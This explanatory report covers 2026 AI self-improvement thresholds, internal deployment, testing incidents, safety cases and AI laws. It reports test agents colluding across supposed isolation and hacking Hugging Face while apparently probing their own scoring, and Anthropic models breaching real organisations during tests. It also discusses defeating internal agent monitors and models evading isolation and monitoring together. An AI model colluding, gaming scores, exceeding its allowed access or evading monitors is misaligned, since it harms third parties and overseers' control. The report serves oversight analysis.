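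Whether this counts as crossing the threshold depends on how strictly one reads the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the policy and the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In a 10 November amendment to its IPO prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with an Anthropic document dated 9 November, which judged that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

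Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. This seems right, because ten models could each fall short of doubling the pace while a company using all of them, along with others it hasn't released, could still double it. In that case, testing one model at a time couldn't show whether the company had doubled its pace.

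Basing the decision on a forecast lets the company act without waiting for months of sustained acceleration, but outsiders can't check a forecast against an existing measurement. Recent forecasts in this field have also been too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Models the public never sees

A month or so of progress explains some of the difference between September and November, but METR had also seen models that Anthropic hadn't released. The document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times using only released models, and METR got 1.9 by adding the unreleased ones.

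Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Release is a sensible time to test for most dangers. A model can't help a stranger make a weapon, for example, until the stranger has access to it. But self-improvement can begin before release, because the people who use a model to build its successor already work for the developer.

The Indian Express describes three internal Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If the company had first tested Model 2 for a release in November, its researchers could have been using it for about four months, and the company would already have trained both successors. Even if the test had shown that Model 2 was dangerously good at research, withholding it from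 the public would not have reversed any research already done with it.

METR found a smaller version of this problem when it reviewed earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, and a warning delayed that long may come after two more models have appeared.

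Developers don't rely only on tests at release. An earlier comparison of company policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that they typically provide for tests before deployment, during training and afterwards. METR's *Featured Research* also lists an exercise in March 2026 in which it tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents internally. (An agent is a model that acts by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

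Testing every model before any employee uses it would be safer, but it would also slow safety research, because the people studying a model's faults have to use it. A company could let a small group study the new model while everyone else keeps the old one. This would work only if the model couldn't do harm during training or testing, and several models did harm at those stages in 2026.

### Incidents during testing

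Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

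On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The Anadolu news agency reported that software from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 outside systems.

These incidents matter here because in each case a test meant to discover a dangerous ability safely caused harm itself, though none of them shows a model improving itself. The agents also seemed interested in how they were scored, which suggests that their scores may be less trustworthy.

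OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. It restarted the training run ten days after publication.

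The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much faster than a week. But if the 70,000 messages in July were spread evenly over the three days of the attack, the agents exchanged nearly 1,000 an hour, so they could still do a good deal before anyone stopped them.

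Anthropic became more cautious in its published judgments. In July, it rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 5 as "very low". By September, it rated the risk from its models as "low" and attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents.

OpenAI also showed that a company can act before a measurement is conclusive. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it applied stricter security to the model from then on. A similar rule for self-improvement would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best evidence and the strongest reason to interpret it favourably.

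### An argument instead of a score

Some researchers want developers to write a safety case before they train or deploy a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and that they can use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment.

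For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't do serious harm before the run ends. The developer could support this claim by showing that the model has no route to outside systems, that monitoring would detect an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each of these points needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge any of them, so they have much more to examine than they would with a benchmark score.

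OpenAI moved partway towards this in August. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and was gathering it from smaller training runs before restarting the largest one. It also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment.

Several safeguards together may be less reliable than they look. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 1,000 runs. But a model good enough at hacking to get past the isolation may also be good enough to avoid the monitoring, which would bring the figure closer to one in 100. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That will help the defences keep up with the attackers, though a defender built like the attacker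 may overlook the same things.

A safety case also describes a particular system, but a model changes throughout training and may end the run with abilities that the developer hadn't considered at the start. The developer would have to say in advance which changes would invalidate the safety case, and stop the run if one of them happened.

### What the law requires

Most of these tests are voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties, and said that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond those duties. The legal news service Mondaq reported in April that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and WXXI News adds that developers have to register from November 2026.

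| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
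| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | From 2028 |

The European Union also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not they sign.

California's law makes part of a voluntary policy legally binding. A large developer can still choose its own thresholds, but once it publishes them in its framework, it has to do what it promised. This may encourage companies to promise less, for example by setting vague thresholds that are harder to break.

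Neither the EU nor California limits how fast AI may accelerate AI research, and such a limit would be difficult to write. METR's estimates of this acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 for the same month, so whether the company complied with a legal limit of 2 would have depended on the method. A duty to measure and report is easier to enforce, and it would at least produce the figures needed to set a limit later.

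The laws are also weaker on internal deployment than on release. OpenAI's legal framework covers the company's released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. California does require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so it may already be using a newer model by the time a summary arrives.

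Critics mainly want independent evaluation added. The critic of OpenAI's "red line" points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5, a spring 2026 model, for biological and hacking risks and for deliberate underperformance, but nobody outside OpenAI assessed its capacity for self-improvement. The critic wants independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a company that profits from continuing shouldn't make that decision itself.

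Anthropic did more than it had to by letting METR in. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended its cuts to METR's report in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and make the danger worse.

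McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a regulator who can read it in confidence. Thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. The Illinois audits might eventually provide a more regular way to check such evidence, if auditors can see unpublished material and question a company's measurements as well as its paperwork. The audits start about fourteen months after METR's report. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than two years.
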